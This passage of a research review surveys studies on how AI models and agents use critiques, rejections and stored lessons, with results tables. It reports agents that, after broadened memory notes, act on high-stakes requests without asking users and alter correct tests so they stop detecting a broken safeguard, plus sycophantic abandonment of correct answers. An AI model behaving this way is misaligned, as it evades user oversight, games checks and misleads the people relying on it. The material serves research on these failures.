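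The researchers turned this into a training method, Critique-GRPO. When all the attempts at a problem fail, the model revises them with the feedback in its context, and the algorithm trains it on the original attempts and a selected revision. The algorithm gives extra weight to successful revisions that the model was unlikely to write unaided. The table gives averages over eight tests in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

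| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Best GRPO variant without revisions | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| Revisions after "incorrect" | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Revisions after "incorrect" and the answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
| Revisions after a step-by-step critique | 47.1% | 68.3% |

After training, the critique's advantage over the bare rejection falls from 48 points to about 2.5 for Qwen2.5-7B, and it is 2.2 for Qwen3-8B. Some shrinkage is expected, because the tests use new problems and the feedback affects only the training problems that the model keeps failing. But the remaining advantage for Qwen2.5-7B is also fragile, because more than 70% of it comes from the two smallest tests, where the difference is three problems on AMC and two on AIME. The advantage for Qwen3-8B is spread more evenly across the tests.

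More detail did not always help. Critiques about three times as long lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average from 47.1% to 46.0%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of finding the important points in a longer text.

### Generic feedback at the right place

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* reports a more controlled comparison in training. The teacher, Qwen3-4B, is a stronger model than the main student, Qwen3-1.7B. In ordinary on-policy distillation, the student writes a solution and the teacher scores every token.

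The teacher tends to repeat the student's errors when it continues the student's work. One test used 85 wrong solutions to problems that the teacher could solve at least half the time. The teacher continued each solution from several cut points. Its accuracy was 82% when it started from scratch, but 29% when it continued from a point near the end of the student's text, and 35% of those late continuations ended in the student's wrong answer. When the student's solution was correct, the teacher's accuracy stayed above 90% throughout.

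The teacher could still recognise errors. When the researchers asked it to list the mistakes in the same partial solutions, between 73% and 81% of those it named were real, according to another model that had the right answer. This held even where the teacher almost never continued the solutions correctly. The measure doesn't cover mistakes the teacher overlooked. The finding fits Maniparambil and colleagues' results on teachers that only score the student's text.

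CriticOPD uses that ability in four steps:

1. The student solves a problem. If the solution is right, training proceeds as usual.
2. If it is wrong, the teacher receives the correct answer and lists the errors, quoting each faulty sentence and giving a short fix.
3. The student keeps its text up to the last listed error, discards the rest, and writes a new ending with the critique in its context.
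4. The teacher scores the new ending with the critique in view. The student trains on it without the critique.

The critique changes what the teacher rewards. The researchers compared one continuation that corrected an error with one that carried on with it. The correction got 1.47 more credit per token with the critique, but only 0.24 more without it.

The student averaged 54.7% on six mathematics tests over three training runs, compared with 50.1% for ordinary distillation. The researchers then varied the information given to the student and teacher in step 3, with one run per version.

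| Feedback for the new ending | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Critique and correct answer | 54.57% | |
| Critique only | 53.72% | −0.85 |
| "Your solution contains errors. Check the previous reasoning and redo it." | 53.11% | −1.46 |
| Correct answer only | 48.67% | −5.90 |
| (ordinary distillation, no new ending) | 50.18% | −4.39 |

The generic message scored 0.61 points lower than the critique without the answer. Runs can differ by about 0.5 points by chance, so this test barely shows any benefit from naming the fault. In a firmer comparison over three runs, the generic message scored 1.78 points below the full feedback, but that feedback also included the correct answer. When the researchers halved the tokens allowed per solution, the generic message scored slightly higher, at 50.9% versus 50.3%.

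The generic message is also not quite a bare rejection. The critic had still found the errors, and the student resumed right after the last one, so the point where the student's text stopped indicated where that error was. The small difference may mean that most of the benefit came from this location information. HINT-SD's placement test, in which corrections helped agents most at the faulty step, is consistent with this.

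Giving the answer without an explanation was harmful. The researchers suspect that the student learned to state the answer without deriving it.

They also trained the same student with Critique-GRPO, and its average fell from 34.1% to 31.9%. The models were smaller than in Zhang and colleagues' experiments and the training recipe differed, but the method's gains evidently don't carry over to every setting.

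### Feedback taken from the grading rules

*REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking results outside mathematics. It has 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an essay addresses a particular point, and GPT-4.1 judges which criteria an answer meets. A model can revise its answer over five turns. In the guided setting, it is told which criteria it failed. In the unguided setting, it gets no feedback and either revises again or stops.

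Most large models could fix nearly all the listed faults when given guidance, but could not identify them on their own. With guidance, most large models passed 90%, and Claude Opus 4.1 improved by 79.7 points to reach 98.4%. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 28.7 points. Without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and finished at 31.3%, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 points.

This shows that strong models can act on named faults, but it is weak evidence about how critiques compare with rejections, because a model in the unguided setting never learns that its answer failed. The feedback also comes from the checklist used for scoring, which real critics rarely have, so following it raises the score unless the model breaks something else.

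Feedback from ordinary users gives a more mixed picture. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, models fixed more of the known problems when they had users' written feedback, but judges preferred the responses revised without it. A revision that focuses too narrowly on the fault a user named can fix that fault and still be worse overall, which a count of fixed faults would miss.

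### Trying again as a control

A second attempt gives a model another chance to succeed whatever the feedback contains, so a fair test must compare revised attempts with an equal number of fresh ones.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) compared detailed feedback with bare rejections in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*. GPT-4 worked on number puzzles, graph colouring and planning problems, and a program that makes no mistakes checked each answer. This checking improved results considerably, but the details in the feedback added little, since simply asking again until the checker accepted an answer kept most of the benefit.

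As described earlier, fresh attempts did at least as well as feedback for the small code models in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, and better than feedback kept in context on Hübotter and colleagues' hard programming problems.

Fresh attempts work when a model's mistakes vary and a reliable checker can pick out a successful attempt. On Chang and Geng's causal questions, a vote over three new answers corrected 30.8% of GPT-4 Turbo's errors, compared with 52.9% for asking "Are you sure?" and 64.1% for GPT-4o's critique. Most of the new answers repeated the same reasoning, and no checker was available to choose among them.

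If the airline agent doesn't think to check fares, its mistake is of the second kind, and it would book the forbidden change again on most attempts.

### Accuracy and narrowness

The first table compares gains in accuracy. Only some of the tests used a bare rejection as the control, so the control matters as much as the gain.

| Test | Control | Gain from the fuller feedback | Agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
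| Causal questions (Chang and Geng) | "incorrect" | 2.9 to 8.1 points | no |
| AIME problems, Llama 4 Maverick (*Feedback Friction*) | "The answer is wrong!" | 26.7 points | no |
| Problems always failed (Critique-GRPO) | "incorrect" | 48.3 points | no |
| New problems after training (Critique-GRPO) | "incorrect" | 2.2 and 2.5 points | no |
| New problems after training (CriticOPD) | generic message at the right place | 1.8 points | no |
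| Customer service and shopping after training (CAFT) | corrected action without a critique | 8.4 points | yes |
| Tool use, correction at the faulty step (HINT-SD) | no feedback | 2.2 and 8.7 points | yes |

Critiques do better in every row, but the gain varies widely. It is largest when a model revises its answer to a problem it could not otherwise solve, and much smaller once the feedback is gone and the problems are new. The two agent tests show that critiques and corrections help agents, but neither compares them with a plain "that was wrong".

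There is much less evidence on narrowness. Apart from the flip tests, the only comparison with a bare rejection comes from Critique-GRPO, which trained models on mathematics and also tested them on science and general knowledge. The table gives the average of those three tests.

| Test | Measure | Bare rejection | Critique | Agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (Chang and Geng) | correct answers flipped | 30.6% | 6.1% or 10.2% | no |
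| GPT-5.2 (Chang and Geng) | correct answers flipped | 30.0% | 14.3% or 27.1% | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Critique-GRPO) | score outside mathematics | 45.2% | 45.7% | no |
| Qwen3-8B (Critique-GRPO) | score outside mathematics | 59.3% | 59.5% | no |

In the first two rows, the lower figure is for the benchmark's critique and the higher one is for GPT-4o's. The last two rows show no meaningful difference. Both kinds of training raised scores outside mathematics well above those of the untrained models, so neither did visible harm there. However, an average over three broad tests could easily hide a change in a specific habit.

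None of these tests measured narrowness in an agent, but a version of the flip test would be easy to run. A researcher could reject, with or without a critique, a run in which the airline agent had correctly moved a flexible ticket, then count how often the agent refuses the next customer entitled to the same change.

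## How far a correction spreads beyond the cases it was meant for

The critique "You did not check whether the fare allows changes" accurately describes the fault at step 4 of the airline run, but the agent has to work out which later requests it covers. Three requests from later customers would show whether the agent gets this right.

| Kind of case | Request | Right response after the correction |
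|---|---|---|
| In-scope: the correction should apply | "Move my basic economy flight from Tuesday to Wednesday." | Look up the fare rule, then refuse |
| Near-scope: it looks similar, but the correction should not apply | "Upgrade my basic economy ticket to business class on the same flights." | Upgrade the ticket, as before |
| Out-of-scope: it is unrelated | "Send me a copy of my receipt." | Send the receipt, as before |

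An agent that now refuses the upgrade has applied a true correction too broadly. This harm differs from a false flip because the critic was right about the run. The upgrade is the hardest of the three requests because it involves the same fare as the forbidden change and may go through the same booking tool.

### Separating the condition from the correction

One way to control the spread is to write down the condition for a correction and check separately whether each input meets it. *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022) corrects text classifiers with sentences such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good." This patch should change how the model classifies "The tacos were the bomb", but not how it classifies a report that the police found a bomb in a restaurant.

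The system splits each patch into a condition c and a consequence q. A "gating head" estimates the probability g(x, c) that the condition holds for the input x, and an "interpreter head" makes a new prediction I(x, q) using the consequence. If f(x) is the original prediction, the patched one is

g(x, c) · I(x, q) + (1 − g(x, c)) · f(x)

Suppose the original model gives the taco review a 0.20 chance of being positive and the interpreter gives it 0.95. With g = 0.9, the result is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.875. For the police report, g should be close to 0, which leaves the original prediction almost unchanged.

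In controlled sentiment tests, the patched model was right every time a patch's condition held and never changed a prediction when it did not. A prompted model, which was given the patch in front of the input, was 68.7% accurate when the condition held and changed 36.2% of its predictions when it did not. On real restaurant reviews with mixed opinions of the food and the service, the prompted model rarely over-applied the patches but often failed to apply them. Its label matched the one the patch called for 55.7% of the time, compared with 79.6% for the patched model.

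The method depends on a developer to write the condition, which in a stored rule consists of the trigger and exceptions. The airline reviewer's critique has no such condition.

### Measuring the spread in a chat model

*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) measured what happens when a model has to work out for itself where feedback applies. The researchers gave 100 pieces of feedback, one at a time, to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They wrote half of them, and GPT-4 wrote the rest. Each was meant for only some contexts. For example, one asked the model to answer specific Python coding questions with only a code snippet.

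For each piece, GPT-4 listed categories of prompts where the feedback might matter, such as data structures in various languages. The researchers then assembled three sets:

- **In-scope:** GPT-4 wrote prompts in each category to which the feedback applies, such as "Write a basic Queue class in Python."
- **Near-scope:** GPT-4 wrote prompts in the same categories that resemble the feedback in wording or topic but call for no change, such as "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?"
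- **Out-of-scope:** The researchers drew prompts at random from a general collection, such as "When did the Haitian revolution begin?"

Their training method, C3PO, starts by having Mistral answer all the prompts without the feedback. For each in-scope prompt, Mistral then revises its answer to follow the feedback, which gives a pair: the revised answer y⁺ and the original y⁻. The loss has three terms:

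L = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ · L_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ · L_SFT(near-scope)

The first term teaches the correction. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. If π is the model in training and π₀ the original, the term averages

−log σ( log[π(y⁺|x) ÷ π₀(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x) ÷ π₀(y⁻|x)] )

where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the revised answer becomes more probable relative to the original one. This term covers only in-scope prompts, so it does not penalise a model that stops explaining anything to anyone.

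The other two terms average −log π(y|x) over the model's original answers to the remaining prompts, which trains it to keep answering them as before. The out-of-scope term covers unrelated prompts, and the near-scope term covers prompts that resemble the corrected cases but where the correction shouldn't apply. For the airline agent, the near-scope term would cover cabin upgrades. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly the training protects the old behaviour.

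GPT-4 compared each new answer with the original model's answer and rated, from −1 to 1, how much better it followed the feedback. Simple rules replaced GPT-4 for 14 pieces of feedback. In-scope adherence is the average rating on in-scope prompts. Out-of-scope change is the average absolute rating on near-scope and out-of-scope prompts, so lower is better. The combined score is the average of in-scope adherence and one minus out-of-scope change, which for C3PO is (0.563 + 1 − 0.150) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.71.

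| Method | In-scope adherence | Out-of-scope change | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.59 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about applicability first | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.60 |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers and on original answers to other prompts | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.62 |
| DPO without the other two terms | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.40 |
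| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.71 |

A model that ignored the feedback would score 0 on both measures, and so 0.5 combined. Unconstrained preference training scored lower than that. Prompting was only slightly better, although the prompt told the model to apply the feedback only where it was relevant.

When the model first reasoned about whether the feedback applied, the spread fell by half, but adherence also fell by two fifths. The gap between the two scores narrowed from 0.174 to 0.156, though it should have widened if the reasoning had helped the model distinguish cases where the feedback applied from cases where it didn't. The reasoning probably made this small model more reluctant to apply the feedback at all, as if it had lowered Murty and colleagues' gate for every input.

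C3PO had an advantage over prompting in this test because its training and test prompts came from the same categories. It might do less well on requests that nobody anticipated. In-scope adherence fell substantially when the researchers used a stronger form of protection, training the model to match the original model's full token probabilities on out-of-scope prompts and not just its answers.

### Whether newer models judge scope better

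Recent tests mostly use stored preferences rather than corrections of failures, but they pose the same problem, because a true statement in the context may not apply to the current request.

In *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026), models wrote formal messages, for example to a tax agent, with the user's preferences in memory. Some preferences, such as bold formatting, suited the message, while others, such as a humorous tone, did not. The researchers then added an instruction to apply only the suitable ones.

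| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable, with the instruction | Suitable, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 88.7% | 12.8% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 87.6% | 40.7% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 87.9% | 14.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 87.3% | 21.5% | 86.6% |

The newer models did clearly better than Mistral, since the instruction greatly reduced the spread and lowered adherence by at most 4 points. Reasoning alone did not help. In the two models that Yoon and colleagues tested with and without reasoning, it increased the use of both suitable and unsuitable preferences. With the instruction added, however, the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B did better on both measures than the version without reasoning. Newer models can evidently judge whether a preference applies, but often do so only when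 told to. The test cases were easy, though, because the researchers kept only those on which all three annotators agreed.

Cases near the edge of a correction's scope remain difficult. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested this with user preferences, keeping the preference and the request the same and changing only the circumstances. In one example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order. The preference should guide the answer when the user has enough credit, but not when the credit covers only coffee from a self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the right reply in both situations when given four options. When it wrote its own answer to the second, it still followed the preference and told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

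Across 1,227 such pairs, Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both situations 66.4% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 57.9% of the time. When the models wrote their own answers, Opus 5 got both right in only 9.3% of scorable pairs and Astra in 17.9%. They usually failed by following the preference in both situations, which Opus 5 did in 88.7% of pairs and Astra in 71.0%. A stricter prompt lowered Astra's figure to 54.0%. The measure includes even implicit reliance on a preference, so some of these answers may have done little harm.

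Preferences also spread to unrelated requests. *PersEvalBench* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that justifies a restaurant choice by citing the user's rule of seeing only original artists at concerts. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o-mini left personal details out of unrelated answers. The model scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory and between 38 and 78 with various memory systems. On a similar task in *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), newer models with access to a user's history scored between 75 and 87. The two tests differ too much to measure progress by comparing their scores.

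### Corrections that agents carry into other tasks

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest test on agents. While doing a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, an agent asked for confirmation. The user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. In a new session, it received a high-stakes request for which checking the situation would reveal a reason to ask the user first. The table shows how often agents acted without asking in 100 everyday scenarios outside coding.

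| Model | No memory | Transcript of the chore | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

A correction can spread when the agent writes the note and again when the agent acts on it. A model judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes a similar case in a simulated laboratory, where a stored lesson recommended heat to change a substance's state, although some of these tasks require cooling. But the transcripts in the table preserved the original context and still led to more unsafe actions. Notes rated relatively narrow were almost as harmful as the broadest ones, with unsafe-action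 rates of 79.1% and 86.0%. Careful wording alone is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

Newer models did better on this test, but not with every kind of correction. In another experiment, users complained that uncritical feedback had failed to point out their errors. With notes from these conversations, Claude Fable 5 claimed to find flaws in 53.9% of sound arguments, and Sonnet 5 in 64.5%. Without notes, no model did so more than 4% of the time.

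Tasks that look alike but need opposite solutions are especially risky. Liang and colleagues first gave agents outdated software tests, which the agents were right to update, and then gave them correct tests that failed because a safeguard in the program was broken. In 82.3% of runs with its own notes, Sonnet 5 altered the correct test so that it no longer detected the defect, compared with 3.2% of runs without memory. *STRATA* (2026) reports that a text-game agent followed a stored procedure for a similar task with the opposite goal and scored −100, whereas an agent without memory solved the task. Linking such cases in memory, so that the agent also retrieves a warning, raised the average score from 78.7 to as much as 96.7.

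Studies of corrections to agents often measure only whether the agent remembers them. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turns a user's corrections into rules with conditions and exceptions. Before the system uses an automatic check for a rule, it tests the check on examples that follow the rule, examples that break it and examples to which it does not apply. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol violated its user's preferences in 39.2% of responses with this system and 81.5% with the best alternative. But applying a rule too widely would not count as a violation.

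*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) reports that complete rewrites of a tool-using agent after a failure broke only 0.3% of its correct answers. However, 186 of the 357 working rewrites left the agent's behaviour exactly the same, and accuracy rose by only 4.4 points. The corrections may therefore look narrow partly because they changed so little.

None of these studies repeats the RLVF comparison on an agent, with a true critique trained into the weights and separate results for similar and unrelated tasks. Methods that train on only chosen turns also need this comparison, because the updated weights affect every later request.

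### A three-set test for any correction

A developer can measure how narrow a correction is by writing the three sets of cases, and the right behaviour for each case, before applying the correction.

The in-scope set for the airline agent should include both flight changes that the fare allows and ones it forbids, because otherwise an agent that refuses every change would pass. Near-scope cases, such as cabin upgrades and extra bags, should separate the intended lesson from the wrong lessons that also fit the critique. The out-of-scope set can be a sample of ordinary requests. None of these cases should appear in the training data or the stored rule.

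The developer then runs the agent several times on every case, applies the correction, and repeats the runs. Three figures describe the result:

- the share of in-scope cases that the agent handles correctly, before and after;
- the share of near-scope cases that it handled correctly before and now gets wrong;
- the same share for out-of-scope cases.

Stephan and colleagues averaged the last two sets in their main table, which can hide damage near the boundary. They also counted any change in behaviour, but an agent's developer mainly needs to know which correct actions the correction broke. Agents vary from run to run, so the developer should also compare two rounds of the uncorrected agent to see how many cases change by chance. Small sets can miss rare damage, since even if none of 50 independent near-scope cases breaks, the true breakage rate could still be about 6%.

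To compare a critique with a bare rejection, the developer would start with two identical copies of the agent, give one the critique and the other the rejection for the same failed run, and test both copies on the same three sets.

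## What vague and mistaken critiques do

A true critique can do harm if an agent applies it too widely, and many critiques are themselves flawed. Suppose the reviewer of the airline run had written one of these instead of "You did not check whether the fare allows changes."

| Defect | Critique | Likely behaviour with the next basic economy customer |
|---|---|---|
| Too vague | "Be more careful with bookings." | The agent adds some precaution, such as reading the flight details back, and makes the change. |
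| Wrong step | "The error is in step 5. Your closing message was too long." | The agent makes the change and confirms it in one line. |
| Wrong cause | "In step 4, you did not ask the customer to confirm." | The agent asks, the customer agrees, and the agent makes the change. |
| Right cause, wrong remedy | "In step 4, you did not check the fare rule. If the fare forbids changes, charge a fee." | The agent checks the rule, charges a fee and makes the change. |

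All four critiques probably lead to another forbidden change. The vague critique is little better than a bare rejection, because the agent still has to guess which of the five suspicious features to fix. If a small model retries with the old run in its context, it may repeat the booking call, since Gumaan found that such models copy calls they have just made. A critique that names the wrong step or cause is harder to catch, because the agent visibly obeys it. A reviewer who sees the agent ask for confirmation may conclude that it has learned. The critique with the wrong remedy adds a new harm, since the customer now pays for a change that the airline does not allow.

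An agent can also misdiagnose a failure on its own. Tayal and colleagues point out that a model may receive an accurate error report from a tool and still attribute the error to the wrong cause.

*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) uses a design that could separate some of these defects in agents. A model plays a student with a particular misconception, then receives feedback on that misconception, feedback on a different one from the same area of mathematics, or a plain statement that the answer is wrong. A model that corrects itself equally often in all three cases is reacting to the rejection and ignoring the diagnosis. In Lee and colleagues' molecule experiment, mismatched explanations led to slightly worse results than no feedback.

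### Giving up correct work within an attempt

A critic may also reject correct work. Researchers usually measure the damage with a short challenge rather than a detailed critique. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a small Qwen model and a small Llama model abandoned more than 40% of their correct answers when a user pushed back, but corrected less than 15% of their wrong ones. The chemistry model in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) was no better at telling good feedback from bad. When told it was wrong, it gave up 22% to 32% of its correct answers and repaired about 6% of its wrong ones.

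These rates determine how reliable a critic has to be. Let f be the share of correct answers that a model abandons after a challenge, and r the share of wrong answers that it repairs. If a fraction w of the challenged answers are wrong, the challenges raise accuracy only when

w · r > (1 − w) · f, or equivalently w > f ÷ (f + r)

The last column of the table applies this formula. The figures for GPT-4 Turbo come from the six-message test by Chang and Geng.

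| Model and message | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired | Share of rejections that must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen model, pushback | 41.8% | 12.5% | 77% |
| Small Llama model, pushback | 43.1% | 14.0% | 75% |
| Chemistry model, told it is wrong | 22–32% | about 6% | 79–84% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, "incorrect" | 30.6% | 81.8% | 27% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, "incorrect" and GPT-4o's critique | 10.2% | 84.7% | 11% |

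A critic that is right about 70% of its rejections would make the first three models worse and GPT-4 Turbo better. GPT-4 Turbo had an easier task, because it answered yes-or-no questions and could repair a wrong answer by switching. According to *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), the ratio of abandoned to repaired answers falls as models grow and reaches 1 at 7 to 8 billion parameters. At that size, at least half of a critic's rejections have to be right to avoid making the model worse.

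Frontier models differ in ways that a single sycophancy rate does not capture. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 replays on eleven frontier models and compared each replay with a control that left out the user's challenge. Some challenges asserted the opposite answer, and others only expressed doubt. Models that held firm against one kind did not reliably hold firm against the other. When a question had a true answer, one model worked through it again and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without any written reasoning.

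Small tests can be misleading. In one of Chang and Geng's tests, GPT-5.2 abandoned 4 of 20 correct answers after being asked "Are you sure?", but in their later test it abandoned none of about 49.

One remedy is Chang and Geng's advice to omit the verdict unless the critic is very confident. Another is to train the model to resist pushback, but *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that this can make a model worse at correcting real mistakes when it receives evidence. After such training, a developer therefore has to measure both how often the model drops a correct answer when the user offers no new information and how often it corrects a wrong answer when the user does offer some.

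### Wrong diagnoses that recur across attempts

Reflexion gives an agent its own reflections on earlier failures when it retries a task. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined published logs of GPT-3.5 using this method in the household game ALFWorld. Of the 134 tasks, 50 required at least one reflection. In 16 of these, at least half of the reflections after the first nearly duplicated an earlier one.

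None of the 121 reflections in those 16 tasks named the right object. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in the coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. The game restated the correct task at the start of every attempt. Dixit and colleagues call it memory confabulation when an agent stores a false account of its task or failure and keeps acting on it.

A rerun of the 16 tasks, with the agent's memory erased before each attempt, tested whether the reflections had caused the failures. The agent solved two tasks on the first attempt, which had taken it seven and eight attempts in the original runs. It failed the other 14 in all ten attempts.

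The evidence that memory did harm is weaker than it looks. The paper's summary states that the agent solved none of the 16 tasks in the original runs, but its table lists 2 to 14 attempts for each. These add up to 121, the same as the number of reflections. An agent stops writing reflections once it succeeds, so it presumably solved a task with only two reflections early. If so, within ten attempts, the agent with memory had solved ten tasks that it could not solve without memory. The agent also often succeeded despite having reflections about another task, so the analysis may have matched some logs to the wrong tasks.

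To fix this, Dixit and colleagues stopped asking the agent to diagnose itself from scratch. A program extracted repeated actions and those that had produced the message "Nothing happens", then put them in the reflection prompt with the task. The agent then named the right object in 134 of 156 reflections, and near-duplicates fell from 64% to 10%. But it solved only three of the 16 tasks, one more than without memory. GPT-4o-mini named the right object every time without this help and solved two tasks, so an accurate reflection evidently doesn't give an agent a skill it lacks.

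In WebShop, 56% of the repeated reflections were vague. They described a symptom, such as clicking the wrong item, but didn't identify which size, colour or price requirement the agent had missed.

### Lessons that endorse the error

If an agent keeps a wrong reflection for other tasks, the error can spread to them. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a customer is not allowed to use travel certificates to pay for a reservation change. The system rejects the payment, and the agent concludes that it performed the steps in the wrong order. It then stores advice to reorder the steps and try the forbidden payment again. The researchers call this a self-confirmation trap, in which the agent makes an error and then stores a lesson that recommends or justifies it.

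Their remedy is to have other models review each lesson before the agent stores it:

1. Two different models attempt the task twice each, without seeing each other's work.
2. A third model compares the four runs with the rules and the tool outputs, and proposes lessons with conditions for their use.
3. The two models that attempted the task review each lesson separately.
4. The system stores a lesson only if both approve.

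Three annotators checked lessons from retail tasks with at least one failed run, without knowing which method had produced each lesson. They found the trap in 22% of lessons that an agent had written about its own single run and in 5% of those that passed the joint review. For ReasoningBank, an existing memory system, the rate was 16%, or 11% when it compared four runs per task.

The researchers also tested the review on a fixed set of proposed lessons, 80% of which were correct.

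| Approval required from | Stored lessons that are correct | Correct lessons kept | Wrong lessons rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80.0% | 100% | 0% |
| One reviewer | 90.0% | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| The other reviewer | 91.7% | 88.0% | 68.0% |
| Both | 96.5% | 82.0% | 88.0% |

Individually, the reviewers missed 40% and 32% of the wrong lessons. Both missed 12%, close to the roughly 13% expected if their mistakes were unrelated, so the two models did not tend to miss the same lessons here. They might on other lessons, because they had attempted the tasks themselves and could keep the same misconception when reviewing. They also only reread the records, without testing the lessons in new runs. Zhu and colleagues caution that a tool's acceptance of an action does not prove that the rules allow it, which is the problem with the airline's booking tool.

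Bad lessons affect an agent's behaviour. On new retail tasks where the agent had retrieved a lesson confirmed to be bad, the researchers kept the lesson, removed it or corrected it, with 60 runs each. With the original lesson, the agent repeated the error in 50% of runs and had a success rate of 40%. Those figures were 30% and 55% without the lesson, and 20% and 65% with the corrected one. Because these cases were selected, the results show how a bad lesson can affect the agent once it is retrieved, but not how often that happens.

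Across new airline, retail and telecom tasks, the full method averaged 85.1%, compared with 81.1% for ReasoningBank with four runs per task and 76.4% without memory. Most of that gain probably came from comparing several runs. In a separate test on the retail tasks that had produced the lessons, the review step added only 1.5 points.

### Lessons drawn from luck

Some runs fail even though the agent made no mistake. Suppose the airline agent correctly changes a flexible ticket, but the booking system times out. A critic told only that the run failed may invent a mistake.

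*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this in 256 invented workplaces, each with a recurring task and two interchangeable tools. In a log of at least 180 past runs per tool, one tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. In a scripted run, an agent chose the better tool, which failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from this run using ReasoningBank's instructions. A new session of the same model then saw the log, the last result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

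Across eleven models, the new session chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when given this lesson, compared with 0.4% when given an irrelevant note instead. The lesson added no new evidence, since the session already included the log and the failure.

Not all of these choices were clear mistakes, because it can make sense to avoid a tool that has just failed if the log doesn't rule out an ongoing outage. The lesson's effect was 18.1 points in workplaces where the log didn't rule one out, and 4.2 points where the log included a statement that failures were independent.

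ReasoningBank's instructions for failed runs ask the writer to explain why the run failed and how to prevent the failure, which assumes the agent made a mistake. Nakayashiki tried two alternatives. The first added a note asking the writer to judge the decision only by what the agent knew beforehand. The second used the same neutral instruction after successes and failures, and allowed the writer to conclude that nothing needed to change. The table shows how often models chose the worse tool.

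| Model | Standard instructions | With the added note | Neutral instruction | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all eleven | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

With the standard instructions, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after a chance failure. Opus 5.5 wrote in one lesson that a single failure was "expected variance". The neutral instruction helped most of the affected models, but Nakayashiki tested it only on chance failures. The instruction might discourage useful lessons when a tool has really broken.

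Lucky successes did almost no harm. When the scripted agent chose the worse tool and it happened to work, the next session chose that tool in 0.4% of cases when given the resulting lesson and 0.3% when given the irrelevant note. The log was enough to correct the error, so an agent without such a log might fare worse.

Some lessons misled the model even though they were not false. In three examples that Nakayashiki printed, the lesson gave the reasonable advice to switch tools after an error during a run, but the model applied it to its first choice of tool in the next run. Rewriting the advice itself would not fix this, because the fault lies in when the model applied it.

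### Stores that an agent writes to itself

A single bad lesson may also influence the lessons that follow it. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of influence using facts, which are simpler than critiques. A store started with ten entries about an invented company, nine of which gave a figure with one wrong digit. At each of 150 steps, a model retrieved eight entries at random, answered a question about the figure and added its answer to the store. The system never deleted anything.

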